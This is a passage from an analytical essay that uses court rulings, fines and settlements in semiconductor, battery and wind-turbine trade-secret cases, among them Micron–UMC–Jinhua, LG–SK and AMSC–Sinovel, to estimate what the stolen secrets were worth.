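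The rule also gives prosecutors a reason to allege a high value, because each extra dollar of alleged value raises the maximum fine by three dollars. President Trump repeated the estimate outside court in a 2019 speech to the United Nations, describing Micron's designs as "valued at up to $8.7 billion", according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024).

### UMC's convictions in Taiwan and the United States

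In the first ruling, in June 2020, Taiwan's Taichung District Court convicted Ho, Wang and a UMC manager, Rong Le-tien, and sentenced them to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison. It also fined UMC NT$100 million (about $3.4 million, according to Clarke's *UMC found guilty of stealing Micron DRAM secrets*). UMC appealed. It maintained that 300 of its engineers had spent more than two years developing the process from its own technology, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan’s UMC faces TWD100 million fine in trade secret theft case* (2020).

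Taiwanese prosecutors had also asked the court to make UMC give up $700 million in gains. That equals the $300 million for equipment plus the $400 million fee, so the prosecutors seem to have treated the whole contract as proceeds of the theft. The court refused. UMC later explained that the judges had found no evidence that it used the secret or that Jinhua received it.

According to a legal blog's summary of the judgment, *UMC and its high-ranking employees were found guilty* (2020), however, Wang's information saved UMC considerable time and cost. Both accounts could be right if the data sped up an early draft but contributed nothing to the process that UMC eventually delivered. UMC had an obvious interest in emphasising the refusal.

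The American case against UMC ended in October 2020, when the company pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. UMC agreed to pay a $60 million fine and help prosecutors pursue Jinhua. In return, prosecutors dropped the espionage and conspiracy charges, along with a civil lawsuit against UMC. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* calls the fine the second largest ever in a criminal trade-secret prosecution.

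UMC admitted that after its IT department found Micron's material on Ho's computer, Chen approved two "off network" laptops so that employees could keep using such material undetected. It also admitted that Wang had used one Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules. The facts in the Justice Department's announcement do not include an admission that UMC passed Micron's secrets to Jinhua, although some news reports said UMC had confessed to this. UMC denies any such transfer and says it worked to remove unauthorised information from the process before delivering the first generation to Jinhua in September 2018.

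UMC's $60 million fine gives a clue to the value of that one secret. The maximum fine for a single count of trade-secret theft is $5 million unless a higher limit applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* gives the higher limits as three times the secret's value or twice the gain or loss from the offence. The fine therefore requires a secret worth at least $20 million to UMC, or a gain or loss of at least $30 million.

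These are minimums, because a judge can fine a company less than the law allows. They also come from a plea deal in which UMC agreed to cooperate against Jinhua. Still, $20 million is a twentieth of the lowest value in the indictment. The comparison is imperfect because the plea covered only one of the eight secrets, and UMC said that secret related to technology that had been in mass production for several years. The indictment also covered Micron's newest generation.

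UMC's lawyers attributed the reduction to weak evidence. In *The Latham Team That Whittled DOJ's 'China Initiative' Case Against UMC* (Todd, 2020), Leslie Caldwell, who led the defence, said her team had shown prosecutors that many of their allegations lacked support. Her colleague Catherine Palmer said parts of the Taiwanese ruling had helped. Defence lawyers naturally describe their results this way, but prosecutors did give up most of the case without a trial.

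### What UMC paid Micron

The plea left open how much UMC owed Micron. A lawyer for UMC spoke of a "great gulf and disparity" between the two companies' valuations, according to the Taipei Times' *UMC agrees deal that helps US pursue Chinese firm* (2020). The judge therefore left any restitution to the civil lawsuit Micron had filed in 2017.

In November 2021, UMC and Micron settled all their disputes worldwide. UMC agreed to make a one-time payment, but the companies did not disclose the amount in their joint announcement (UMC, 2021). UMC did not expect the payment to affect its finances significantly (Taipei Times, 2021).

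For the last quarter of 2021, UMC reported an "other loss" of NT$2.10 billion, which included both the settlement payment and losses on financial instruments. At the exchange rate Focus Taiwan used a few weeks later (NT$20 million to $718,947), the entire loss was about $75 million. The payment was probably smaller, because the total includes the financial losses. It could have been larger if UMC had set money aside in an earlier quarter or if unrelated gains reduced the total. The accounts show no sign of a payment near $400 million.

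Even the exact figure would be hard to interpret, because the settlement ended claims by both companies. UMC had won a patent case against Micron in China, and Clarke links that dispute to a Chinese ban on Micron DRAM. Micron may have accepted less money in return for an end to the litigation there. The companies also said they looked forward to doing business together. UMC had its own reasons to settle, since it earned more than a third of its revenue in the United States.

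In January 2022, soon after the settlement, an appeals court in Taiwan acquitted Rong, cut UMC's fine by 80 percent to NT$20 million (about $0.7 million) and gave Ho and Wang probation instead of prison. TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022) reports that the court took account of the settlement, the engineers' guilty pleas and Micron's decision not to oppose leniency. The reasons for reducing the fine had little to do with what the design rules were worth.

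### Jinhua, export controls and Micron's business in China

The US government did more damage to Jinhua through export controls than through the courts. The same week that prosecutors announced the charges, the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling components or services to Jinhua, as Data Center Dynamics reported. UMC suspended the joint project.

Jinhua depended heavily on American suppliers. In October 2016, according to the indictment, Chen and others from UMC and Jinhua visited Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA Tencor, three makers of chip-manufacturing equipment in California, to help get production started. Manufacturing instructions are worth far less to a company that cannot buy or maintain the machines. The same Micron files might have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Jinhua in 2016 and very little after the ban.

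The U.S. Department of Justice also asked a court to ban imports of products containing DRAM made by Jinhua or UMC (*United States' Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2018). The export ban took effect without a trial, so Jinhua lost much of what it could have gained from the technology more than five years before a judge ruled on the theft allegations.

Micron and Jinhua settled in December 2023. Micron confirmed only that the settlement was global and that the two companies had dismissed all litigation between them. Neither has published a sum, so it is unclear whether Jinhua paid Micron anything.

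Micron's business in China gave it a reason to accept terms that had little to do with damages. China had barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure, which the Daily Journal describes as retaliation for the American measures against Jinhua. Ending a lawsuit against a state-owned company might have helped Micron's standing with the Chinese government, which could have been worth more than a payment from a company unable to buy American equipment. This is a guess without the settlement's terms, but it is a reason not to assume that the settlement reflects what the secrets were worth.

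In February 2024, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua after a non-jury trial. Prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data through UMC, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. The judge announced the decision orally and issued a one-page order without detailed reasons. It is unclear whether the civil settlement affected the verdict, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges* notes.

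Because Chesney acquitted Jinhua, she never had to put a value on the secrets. The acquittal does not show that Jinhua gained nothing, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in a civil case. But it removes the main support for treating Jinhua's contract with UMC as a purchase of stolen technology.

### What Jinhua agreed to pay for

The $700 million in the contract was the price of a development project. Of that, $300 million paid for equipment that any such project would need, with or without stolen files. The remaining $400 million was a fee that covered the engineers' work, their lawful know-how, UMC's profit and perhaps the expected value of secrets that former Micron employees would bring.

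There is no public breakdown of the fee, but UMC's account of 300 engineers working for two years allows a rough estimate of the labour cost. If each engineer cost UMC $200,000 a year, including overheads, labour would have cost $120 million. The remaining $280 million would have had to cover test wafers, materials, profit and any premium for speed or access to secrets. A different labour cost would change the split, but the secrets could account for the whole fee only if everything else UMC supplied was worthless.

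At the same assumed cost, the $20 million implied by UMC's fine would pay the team for four months, which is a plausible saving from a detailed set of design rules. The indictment's minimum of $400 million would pay the team for almost seven years, and $8.75 billion would pay it for about 146 years. Micron surely spent more on research than a follower would need to, and development involves much more than salaries, but $8.75 billion is still very hard to explain as an avoided cost.

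The timing also makes it unlikely that Jinhua was paying for particular files. According to the indictment, the companies reached their agreement around January 2016. Ho had already brought over documents on the newer generations, but Wang did not download the design rules until February 28 and took several of the other files in April. UMC dates the final agreement to May 2016, after Wang had left Micron, but Taiwan's economics ministry approved the deal in April, so the main terms were probably settled before then.

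The recruitment of Micron's staff is better evidence that Jinhua valued what they knew. According to the blog's summary, the Taichung court found that part of Ho's salary came from Jinhua. But Jinhua may have wanted Ho, a former Micron engineer, for skills he could lawfully use, and the summary doesn't give the amount Jinhua contributed.

The amount Jinhua paid is uncertain as well. The blog mentions an allegation that UMC received the full $400 million. But the fee depended on progress, the contract covered two generations of technology, and UMC mentions delivering only the first before the project stopped. Like the shares Uber promised for Otto, the $400 million was the price to be paid if the project succeeded.

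The contract is better evidence of what lawful development would have cost. If UMC could have developed the process lawfully for the agreed price, Jinhua would have had little reason, except to save time, to pay more than $700 million for stolen files that served the same purpose. It would probably have paid less, because it would still have needed equipment and engineers to turn the files into a working production line. This limit applies only to the older technology in the contract, which UMC says resembled chips in mass production since at least 2012. Micron's 1xnm process could have been worth more to a company able to use it. The limit would also be too low if UMC had underpriced the work because Chen expected to rely on Micron's files.

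Jinhua may have been willing to pay much more than the contract price for a working process. Its $5.65 billion of funding was of little use without a way to make DRAM, and the two payments to UMC totaled only about 12 percent of that sum. Jinhua also served a national goal of making memory chips in China, so its owners might have accepted losses that a commercial buyer would have refused. The contract price is therefore only a lower bound on what Jinhua would have paid, and Jinhua would have had no reason to reveal its limit to UMC.

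## Chip and battery disputes that ended in disclosed payments

UMC never disclosed what it paid Micron, but three disputes between large Asian manufacturers ended in payments of a published amount. Each payment also covered things other than the trade secrets, and in the largest deal the threat of losing the American market may have influenced the amount more than the value of the secrets did.

### TSMC and SMIC

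TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, settled twice with SMIC, the largest foundry in mainland China. According to Taiwan Today, SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million over five years, and the companies licensed their patents to each other for six years. Taiwan Today describes the lawsuit behind that deal as a patent case, so the $175 million is weak evidence of what any trade secret was worth.

TSMC sued SMIC again in California in August 2006. It accused SMIC of copying stolen information down to the typographical errors and using it to make chips of the 0.13-micron generation and newer, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. TSMC wanted about $1 billion and an order to stop SMIC from selling in the United States any wafers made with the disputed technology. On November 4, 2009, the jury sided with TSMC on 61 of 65 trade-secret claims. *SMIC Stole Taiwan Semiconductor Trade Secrets* (Davis, 2009)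 reported that SMIC could owe more than $2 billion in damages.

The companies settled five days later, before the jury had set any damages. SMIC (2009) announced that it would pay $200 million in instalments through 2013. It would also give TSMC about 8 percent of its shares and a warrant to buy more shares at a fixed price. A stock trader in Taipei valued the shares and warrant at $90.2 million, which brings the total to $290.2 million (CNIPA's *Chip Makers Reach Another Court Settlement*).

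That total overstates what the verdict cost SMIC. The new agreement cancelled about $40 million that the company still owed under the 2005 deal, so the extra cost was about $250 million. SMIC also had several years to pay the $200 million in cash. Only $30 million was due in 2009, and at a discount rate of 10 percent the payments were worth about $168 million on the day of the agreement.

In return, SMIC could keep using the disputed secrets as long as it kept them confidential, and TSMC promised not to sue over them. The payment therefore resembles a licence fee, agreed years late, for past and future use. SMIC also received fewer patent rights than under the 2005 deal. TSMC (2009) reported that the companies had ended their patent cross-licence, which had at most about two years left.

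Surprisingly, TSMC accepted 29 percent of its claim after winning on nearly every secret. The jury had already largely decided who would win, so the discount must have had another cause. TSMC may have expected the jury to award much less than $1 billion. It may also have doubted that SMIC could pay. If 8 percent of SMIC's shares plus the warrant were worth $90.2 million, the whole company was worth at most about $1.1 billion, roughly what TSMC was claiming. A full award could have bankrupted SMIC and left TSMC competing with other creditors for payment. The settlement may therefore understate what the technology was worth to SMIC.

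### Toshiba and SK Hynix

Toshiba sued SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip company, in Tokyo in March 2014 over NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and memory cards. It alleged that an employee of SanDisk, its American manufacturing partner, had copied technical material in 2008 and that SK Hynix had used it. Toshiba sought 109.15 billion yen, or about $1.07 billion, according to Electronics360's *Toshiba, SK Hynix Settle NAND Flash Theft Dispute* (2014).

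That December, SK Hynix agreed to pay $278 million, about 26 percent of the claim. SK hynix (2014) called the payment an "agreement fee" and said the companies had also extended their patent cross-licence and product supply agreements. Hansen reports in *Toshiba and SK Hynix Settle Lawsuit and Expand Collaboration* that they planned to work together on nanoimprint lithography, a way of stamping circuit patterns onto chips. They had been developing another type of memory together since 2011.

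Companies that trade with each other can include part of a settlement in their trading terms. Suppose Toshiba bought $400 million of DRAM a year from SK Hynix and the new supply agreement cut the price by 5 percent. Toshiba would save $100 million over five years, and the announced fee would not include that amount. SK Hynix could also have agreed to a higher fee in exchange for better terms elsewhere.

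The $278 million also went to only one of the two companies that claimed to be victims. The other, SanDisk, sued SK Hynix separately and settled in August 2015. SK Hynix agreed to pay licence fees and royalties and to supply SanDisk with DRAM, under agreements running to March 2023 (StorageNewsletter's *SanDisk and SK Hynix Announce Expanded IP and Commercial Relationship* (2015)). An estimate of what the alleged copying cost SK Hynix would have to include those payments.

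### LG and SK Innovation

The largest of the three settlements was between two South Korean makers of electric-car batteries. In April 2019 LG Chem, which later moved its battery business into LG Energy Solution, filed a complaint with the U.S. International Trade Commission accusing SK Innovation of using its trade secrets. The commission can block imports but does not award damages.

The U.S. International Trade Commission found SK in default because it had destroyed too much evidence, so LG won without a full hearing on the secrets. The *Commission Opinion* (2021) describes a spreadsheet of 980 documents that an SK manager had picked out for deletion by searching for words such as "LG" and "competitor". SK could not find 368 of them, and the manager had sent out at least 75 such lists.

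LG's list of 22 secrets included its whole production process and its bill of materials (the list of everything that goes into a battery), according to Asia Economy's *US ITC Rules "SK Inno Violated LG Trade Secrets" (Comprehensive)*. SK had also taken information about LG's prices. The commission found this consistent with SK's proposal being the cheapest, in a passage quoted by Collision Repair Magazine. Pricing information can be worth a whole contract to a bidder, even though it doesn't improve the battery.

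In February 2021 the U.S. International Trade Commission banned imports of the disputed SK batteries and components for ten years. Under its *Notice of the Commission's Final Determination Finding a Violation of Section 337* (2021), SK could still import components to make batteries in the United States for a Ford truck for four years and for Volkswagen cars for two, as well as replacement batteries for Kia cars already on the road.

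The ten years were an estimate of SK's head start. Baek (2021) reports that the commission agreed with LG that SK could not have developed the information in less time. The R Street Institute's *Despite Surprise Carveout, ITC’s EV Battery Ban Stirs Controversy* called ten years "a curiously round number". SK's own records would have been the best evidence of what its engineers could do unaided, but many of them were gone.

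The president had until April 12 to veto the ban. On April 11, LG Energy Solution and SK Innovation announced that SK would pay LG 2 trillion won, or $1.8 billion.

LG had reportedly asked for more than 3 trillion won, while SK had offered about 1 trillion. Choi sets out their arguments in *LG and SK Step Back*. LG cited its research spending of more than 5 trillion won, the ten-year head start, and payments of 400 billion to 450 billion won in disputes over much smaller markets, such as botulinum toxin. SK replied that its new plant in Georgia was years from making a profit, and that the largest punitive award in an American federal court had been about 1 trillion won. Only the head start bore directly on what SK had gained from the secrets. The final figure was about halfway between the demand and the offer, so the companies may simply have split the difference.

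SK agreed to pay 500 billion won in each of 2021 and 2022, then a royalty on its worldwide battery sales from 2023. Choi (2021), in *LG "Recognition of Intellectual Property Rights"*, reports an industry estimate that a royalty of about 1.5 percent would bring in the remaining 1 trillion won in five to six years. The companies had already fixed the total, so the royalty rate determined how quickly SK would pay and should not be read as the market rate for LG's technology. SK recorded the two lump sums at a present value of 976.3 billion won, according to Hwang (2021), in *SK Inno "LG Settlement Lump Sum Pre-recognized at 1 Trillion Won"*.

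The companies also dropped all their battery lawsuits in both countries and promised not to bring new ones for ten years. That ended a patent dispute in which SK had won an initial ruling weeks earlier, according to *SK Innovation resolves global patent dispute with LG Chem* (2021) by Jones Day, SK's law firm. The commission permanently lifted the import ban in June (U.S. International Trade Commission, *Commission Decision To Institute a Rescission Proceeding*, 2021).

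| Dispute | Claim or demand | Payment | Share of claim | Form of payment | What else the deal included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and SMIC, 2009 | About $1 billion | $290 million | 29% (20% in cash) | Instalments, shares and a warrant | Continued use of the secrets, end of lawsuits, cancellation of $40 million of debt |
| Toshiba and SK Hynix, 2014 | $1.07 billion | $278 million | 26% | Fee | Patent licences, supply agreements, joint research |
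| LG and SK, 2021 | Over 3 trillion won | 2 trillion won ($1.8 billion) | Up to 67% | Lump sums, then a royalty | Access to the US market, end of lawsuits, ten years without new ones |

The share of its demand that LG received is not directly comparable with the other two. Toshiba and TSMC were suing for damages, and a plaintiff has little reason to keep such a claim low. LG demanded 3 trillion won in private talks, reportedly justifying the figure partly by the commission's ruling. LG may have received a larger share because it had a stronger bargaining position, or because its initial demand was more realistic.

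### How an import ban raises the price

Unlike a damages award, an import ban involves no apportionment. The U.S. International Trade Commission's order against SK covered batteries that used "any of the LG Trade Secrets", so using one secret in one production step was enough to keep out the whole battery.

Suppose a company has built an American battery plant that earns $150 million a year after running costs, and would earn $130 million without a stolen recipe for coating electrodes. If the recipe's owner had offered a licence before the theft, the company would have paid no more than the $20 million difference each year, or $200 million over ten years (ignoring interest).

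Suppose the owner wins a ten-year ban on the components the plant needs, which applies only while the company uses the recipe. As with an injunction, how much the company would pay to escape the ban depends on how quickly it can switch to a lawful recipe.

| Time needed to replace the recipe | Cost of the ban over ten years ($ million) |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| One year | 330 |
| Five years | 850 |
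| Ten years | 1,500 |

If the company needs a year, it loses $150 million while the plant stands idle and then $20 million in each of the next nine years. If it needs all ten years, it loses everything the plant would have earned. The owner can then demand up to $1.5 billion for a recipe that adds $200 million. The calculation excludes the cost of building the plant, because that money is gone either way, but having already spent it is why the company is trapped. Before construction, it could have refused an excessive price and built elsewhere.

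The commission's ten-year estimate therefore matters for the settlement as well as for the length of the ban. If the estimate was right, SK was in the position shown in the table's last row, apart from the exceptions for Ford and Volkswagen. SK was investing $2.6 billion in its Georgia factories, according to Electric Cars Report's *LG Energy Solution, SK Innovation reach $1.8 billion settlement* (2021), and the settlement let it finish them. The payment equaled about 70 percent of that investment.

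SK had some bargaining power too. It said it might leave the United States, which would have deprived Georgia of a large employer and left Ford and Volkswagen looking for another supplier. LG responded in interviews by suggesting that it could run the Georgia plant itself. SK could also hope for a presidential veto. It could not expect much help from the commission, which, according to the R Street Institute, had refused only three such bans in its history, the last more than 35 years earlier. Both sides had reason to settle before the president decided.

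The published terms of the 2 trillion won settlement do not separate payment for the technology from payment for lifting the ban. Choi puts SK's battery orders in early 2021 at about 70 trillion won, so the settlement came to roughly 3 percent of them. That could be a reasonable licence fee for a competitor's entire production process. But many of those orders may have been for customers outside the United States, whom the ban could not affect, so the payment could also have been a high price for staying in one country.

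### Prosecutions over Samsung and TSMC technology

Recent criminal cases in South Korea and Taiwan involve technology at least as valuable as any in these settlements, but they offer much less evidence of its price. In the Korean case, former Samsung employees passed an 18-nanometre DRAM process to CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won developing the process, and estimates of the harm to the Korean economy run to tens of trillions of won, according to a Korean newspaper report (유, 2026, *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야”*).

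The evidence that CXMT used Samsung's technology is far stronger than the evidence of use against Fujian Jinhua. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reports a Korean court's finding that a plan called "Project Hefei" copied a 620-step recipe. A former Samsung engineer surnamed Jeon testified about CXMT's origins, and TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) says the leak let CXMT skip years of research. Another former Samsung employee, a manager appealing a conviction, admitted in September that the process CXMT used was Samsung's (채, 2026, *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*).

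The 1.6 trillion won is what the research cost Samsung. As a follower, CXMT might have spent less on the same work, but the figure also leaves out the head start CXMT gained, which may have mattered more to it than the money.

The estimate of tens of trillions of won is harder to assess. 유 puts CXMT's share of the world DRAM market at about 5 percent, while Tom's Hardware puts it at 10. In the Micron case in 2018, US prosecutors put the size of the market at $50 billion. Five percent of that is $2.5 billion a year, or about 2.8 trillion won at the exchange rate in the LG settlement. At that rate, CXMT would need about seven years to reach 20 trillion won in sales. Korean companies would not have made all those sales, and they would have had costs on the ones they did make. The harm could still be that large if CXMT's extra supply pushed down prices, because even a small fall would reduce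 what Samsung earned on every chip it sold. Either way, the estimate reflects CXMT's factories, staff and funding as well as the stolen process.

The penalties are no better a guide to the technology's value. 유 contrasts the estimated harm with a prison sentence of six years and four months. On December 3, 2026, prosecutors asked a Seoul court to sentence two former CXMT employees, both previously at Samsung, to ten and seven years in prison (진, 2026, *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형*).

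The Taiwanese case concerned TSMC's 2-nanometre process, but the recipient was one of TSMC's suppliers. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which sells chip-making equipment. From 2023 to 2025, Chen persuaded engineers still at TSMC to share confidential files, including some on etching equipment, and photographed the files. Prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win more of TSMC's orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

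In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison, four fewer than prosecutors had sought, and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six years. It fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million, more than the NT$120 million prosecutors had requested. The court suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million (about $3.1 million) to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Chen's sentence became final in July, when Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected an appeal (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

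The NT$100 million is tiny for information about one of the world's most advanced manufacturing processes. But ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* reports that the court was punishing the company for failing to supervise an employee, and that TSMC had said Tokyo Electron Taiwan was not a competitor and the secrets had gone no further. A rival foundry could have used the files to take TSMC's customers, and would presumably have paid far more for them than an equipment supplier that could use them to sell TSMC more machines.

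## American Superconductor and Sinovel: stolen wind-turbine software

In January 2018 a jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, of stealing software from its American supplier, and prosecutors showed that Sinovel had installed it in working turbines. There is much less doubt here than in the cases where Uber denied using Waymo's secrets and prosecutors could not prove that Fujian Jinhua misappropriated Micron's. The Sinovel case also produced half a dozen dollar figures, from $1.5 million to more than $1 billion.

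American Superconductor, now called AMSC, sold Sinovel electrical controls for turbines and the software that ran them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin* describes two of the products. The PM3000 was part of the system that regulated the flow of electricity from a turbine to the grid. Low-voltage ride-through software kept the turbine running when grid voltage briefly dipped. Without it, many turbines can shut down at once, just when the grid is short of power. Chinese rules required turbines to have this ability, according to CleantechIQ's *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (2012), so Sinovel needed the software for its existing turbines as well as new ones.

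AMSC depended even more on Sinovel, which provided 67 to 70 percent of its revenue, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2014) against a man who had traded on inside news of the companies' falling-out.

### How Sinovel got the code

AMSC had encrypted its software, and its managers doubted that Sinovel could break the encryption. Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who headed automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary and was unhappy after a demotion. His lawyer said Sinovel promised him $1.7 million over six years, according to Power Magazine. That was about double his salary. CleanTechies' *Wind Turbine Case Not So Civil*, a patent lawyer's summary of the indictment, adds that the contract disguised the arrangement as a job with a Chinese maker of turbine blades.

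On March 7, 2011, Karabasevic downloaded the PM3000's source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. Source code is the form of a program that engineers can read and change. Turbines run object code, a machine-readable translation that is much harder to alter. With the source code, Karabasevic could build a version for Sinovel that got around AMSC's protections. Eco-Business' *China's Sinovel charged with stealing trade secrets* reports that Karabasevic fixed the code after a Sinovel manager complained of error messages. A Sinovel employee told him it was "all because of you" when the modified software passed a test with a simulated voltage dip.

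Sinovel could now upgrade its turbines without AMSC. It could also use cheaper components, a prosecutor said in GBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018). On March 31, 24 days after the download, Sinovel refused to accept AMSC's latest shipments or pay down its overdue bills. AMSC learned of the theft only in June, according to EEPower's *China's Sinovel Indicted in the United States for Stealing AMSC Trade Secrets*.

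Karabasevic confessed, and an Austrian court sentenced him to 12 months in jail and ordered him to pay €200,000 in damages (North American Windpower's *Ex-AMSC Engineer Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage*). Sinovel had installed software compiled from the stolen code in several new turbines in Massachusetts, which provided proof that it had used the code. The turbines' American builders helped the investigators.

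Sinovel said it had ended the relationship because AMSC's products fell short of the contracts. It also said it did not need AMSC's secrets after five years of work by more than 800 engineers, according to Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel*. That claim is hard to reconcile with its reliance on Karabasevic to make the code work.

### What each sum measures

Most of the figures come from *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, the U.S. Department of Justice's July 2018 announcement of the sentence.

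| Sum | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's contract | $1.7 million | The promised price of Karabasevic's help and six years of his work |
| Unpaid bills and remaining orders | Over $800 million | AMSC's revenue from equipment, software and services |
| Loss found at sentencing | Over $550 million | Harm to AMSC, for the purpose of punishment |
| Fall in AMSC's market value | Over $1 billion | Investors' view of the whole company |
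| Criminal fine | $1.5 million | The most the court thought the law allowed |
| Settlement | $57.5 million | The price of ending all the companies' disputes |

The engineer's contract is a poor guide to what the software was worth to Sinovel. About half the money would only have replaced the salary Karabasevic was giving up, and he was supposed to work for it. A thief pays an insider enough to win him over, and that amount depends on the insider's salary, grievances and fear of prison. Sinovel may not have paid even what the contract promised. IPWatchdog (2018) puts his advance at €15,000, and PI Magazine Asia's *Sinovel Indicted for Stealing Trade Secrets* reports that he received only $20,000, roughly the same amount, and never got the job.

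The $800 million consists of more than $100 million that Sinovel owed for past deliveries and more than $700 million of future orders. Both amounts are revenue, so AMSC's lost profit was smaller.

The judge's loss figure is harder to interpret because the announcement gives no breakdown. In 2018, $550 million was also the threshold for the top step of the sentencing guidelines' loss table, so the judge may have had no reason to calculate the loss more exactly. If the loss consisted only of the $100 million debt and the profit on $700 million of orders, AMSC's profit margin on those orders would have had to be at least 64%. That is very high for a company selling electrical hardware, so the judge probably counted other losses too.

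The fine has even less to do with the secret's value. Prosecutors originally said that Sinovel could owe twice the alleged loss on each of three counts. Foley (2013) pointed out in *China's corporate spying* that this came to $4.8 billion, more than the company's total assets of $4.6 billion. The actual fine came to $500,000 per count. One likely reason is that the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum fine, and in this case the judge had determined the amount of the loss. It is less clear why the court did not use the $5 million limit in the trade-secret statute.

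### Separating the theft from the broken contracts

AMSC's share price shows how easily losses from the theft can be confused with losses from Sinovel's refusal to accept shipments. AMSC announced the refusal on April 5, 2011, and the next day its shares fell from $24.88 to $14.47. The company had about 50.9 million shares that September, according to its *Form 10-K* (2011), so the fall reduced its market value by roughly $530 million, about half of the $1 billion loss that prosecutors attributed to the theft. But nobody at AMSC knew about the theft until June, so investors were reacting to the loss of the company's main customer. AMSC also had to restate two quarters of accounts that year, which probably hurt the shares too.

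The theft could still have caused that loss if Sinovel would have honoured its contracts without the stolen code. But Sinovel began paying late around September 2010, several months before the conspiracy began, according to the dates in the indictment. China had 80 turbine makers in a market with room for 10, and falling prices were hurting all of them. AMSC told investors in April that it expected Sinovel to reduce its stock of parts before accepting more, so Sinovel may simply have ordered more than it could use.

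But Sinovel refused the shipments soon after getting the code. Without the code, breaking with AMSC would have left thousands of turbines dependent on a supplier Sinovel had just stopped paying, so it might have tried to renegotiate the orders instead.

Let *q* be the chance that Sinovel would have honoured the contracts without the theft. The theft's share of the lost profit is then *q* times the total. If AMSC expected a 40 percent profit margin on $700 million of orders, it lost $280 million in profit. The theft accounts for $70 million of that if *q* is 25 percent, and $210 million if *q* is 75 percent. The rest is due to an ordinary breach of contract. The unpaid bills are a separate loss that isn't due to the theft, because Sinovel owed that money whether or not it stole anything.

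AMSC's lawsuits in China claimed these losses separately. In its annual report for the year to March 2017, AMSC put the unpaid bills at about $70 million including interest, and the undelivered goods at $667 million. These figures are lower than the prosecutors' partly because the yuan had weakened. AMSC claimed another $421 million for the trade secrets and $6 million for copyright infringement. The $421 million is AMSC's only figure meant to cover the trade secrets alone, but it is a plaintiff's claim. If it included profits on goods Sinovel had already contracted to buy, AMSC was claiming some of the same money twice.

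### What the $57.5 million bought

The companies settled on July 3, 2018, three days before the sentencing. AMSC's *Form 8-K* (2018) includes the full agreement, which is unusual for a trade-secret case. Sinovel agreed to pay $32.5 million at once and $25 million within ten months of the sentence. It paid the second instalment by late December, more than four months early, as AMSC (2018) announced. Under the sentence, Sinovel also owed other victims $850,000.

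The agreement treats the $57.5 million as restitution for the crime, but it also describes both instalments as "overdue payment" and sets the fee for a software licence at zero. Under that wording, Sinovel paid 82 percent of its $70 million in old bills and nothing for the secrets. Sinovel did not admit the theft when it reported the settlement to the Shanghai stock exchange, according to Caixin Global's *Sinovel to Pay More Than $50 Million in Trade-Secrets Case* (2018), so it had reason to prefer wording that made the payment look like an ordinary commercial debt.

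Sinovel also dropped its own claims of about $189 million against AMSC and gave up any right to repairs or warranties. In return, it could keep using certain AMSC software in its main type of turbine. The settlement did not give Sinovel full use of what it took, because Sinovel could use the PM3000 software only as object code, and the agreement excludes disputes over the PM3000's source code, which Karabasevic had stolen.

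### Was the software worth little, or was the money hard to collect?

Sinovel may have paid so little because the software was worth little to it beyond the purchases it avoided. Those savings were smaller than the $800 million because Sinovel still needed hardware. AMSC alleged that a Chinese supplier's converters had replaced its own in some turbines. If substitutes for $700 million of AMSC equipment cost $500 million, Sinovel would have saved $200 million, or less if it didn't need that much equipment.

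By 2018 Sinovel had much less use for the software. Its annual report, *2019 年年度报告* (2020), puts its 2017 revenue at 140.7 million yuan, or about $21 million. A company selling so few turbines would not pay much for a licence to put old software in new ones. In early 2011, however, Sinovel was the world's second-largest turbine maker and was producing thousands of turbines a year, so the software could have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars to it then.

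The other explanation is that AMSC could not have collected a much larger sum. An American court can seize property in the United States, but Sinovel had left little there, and no treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments. Prosecutors wrote that Sinovel "fled from the United States" in 2013 to avoid the charges, according to BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case*.

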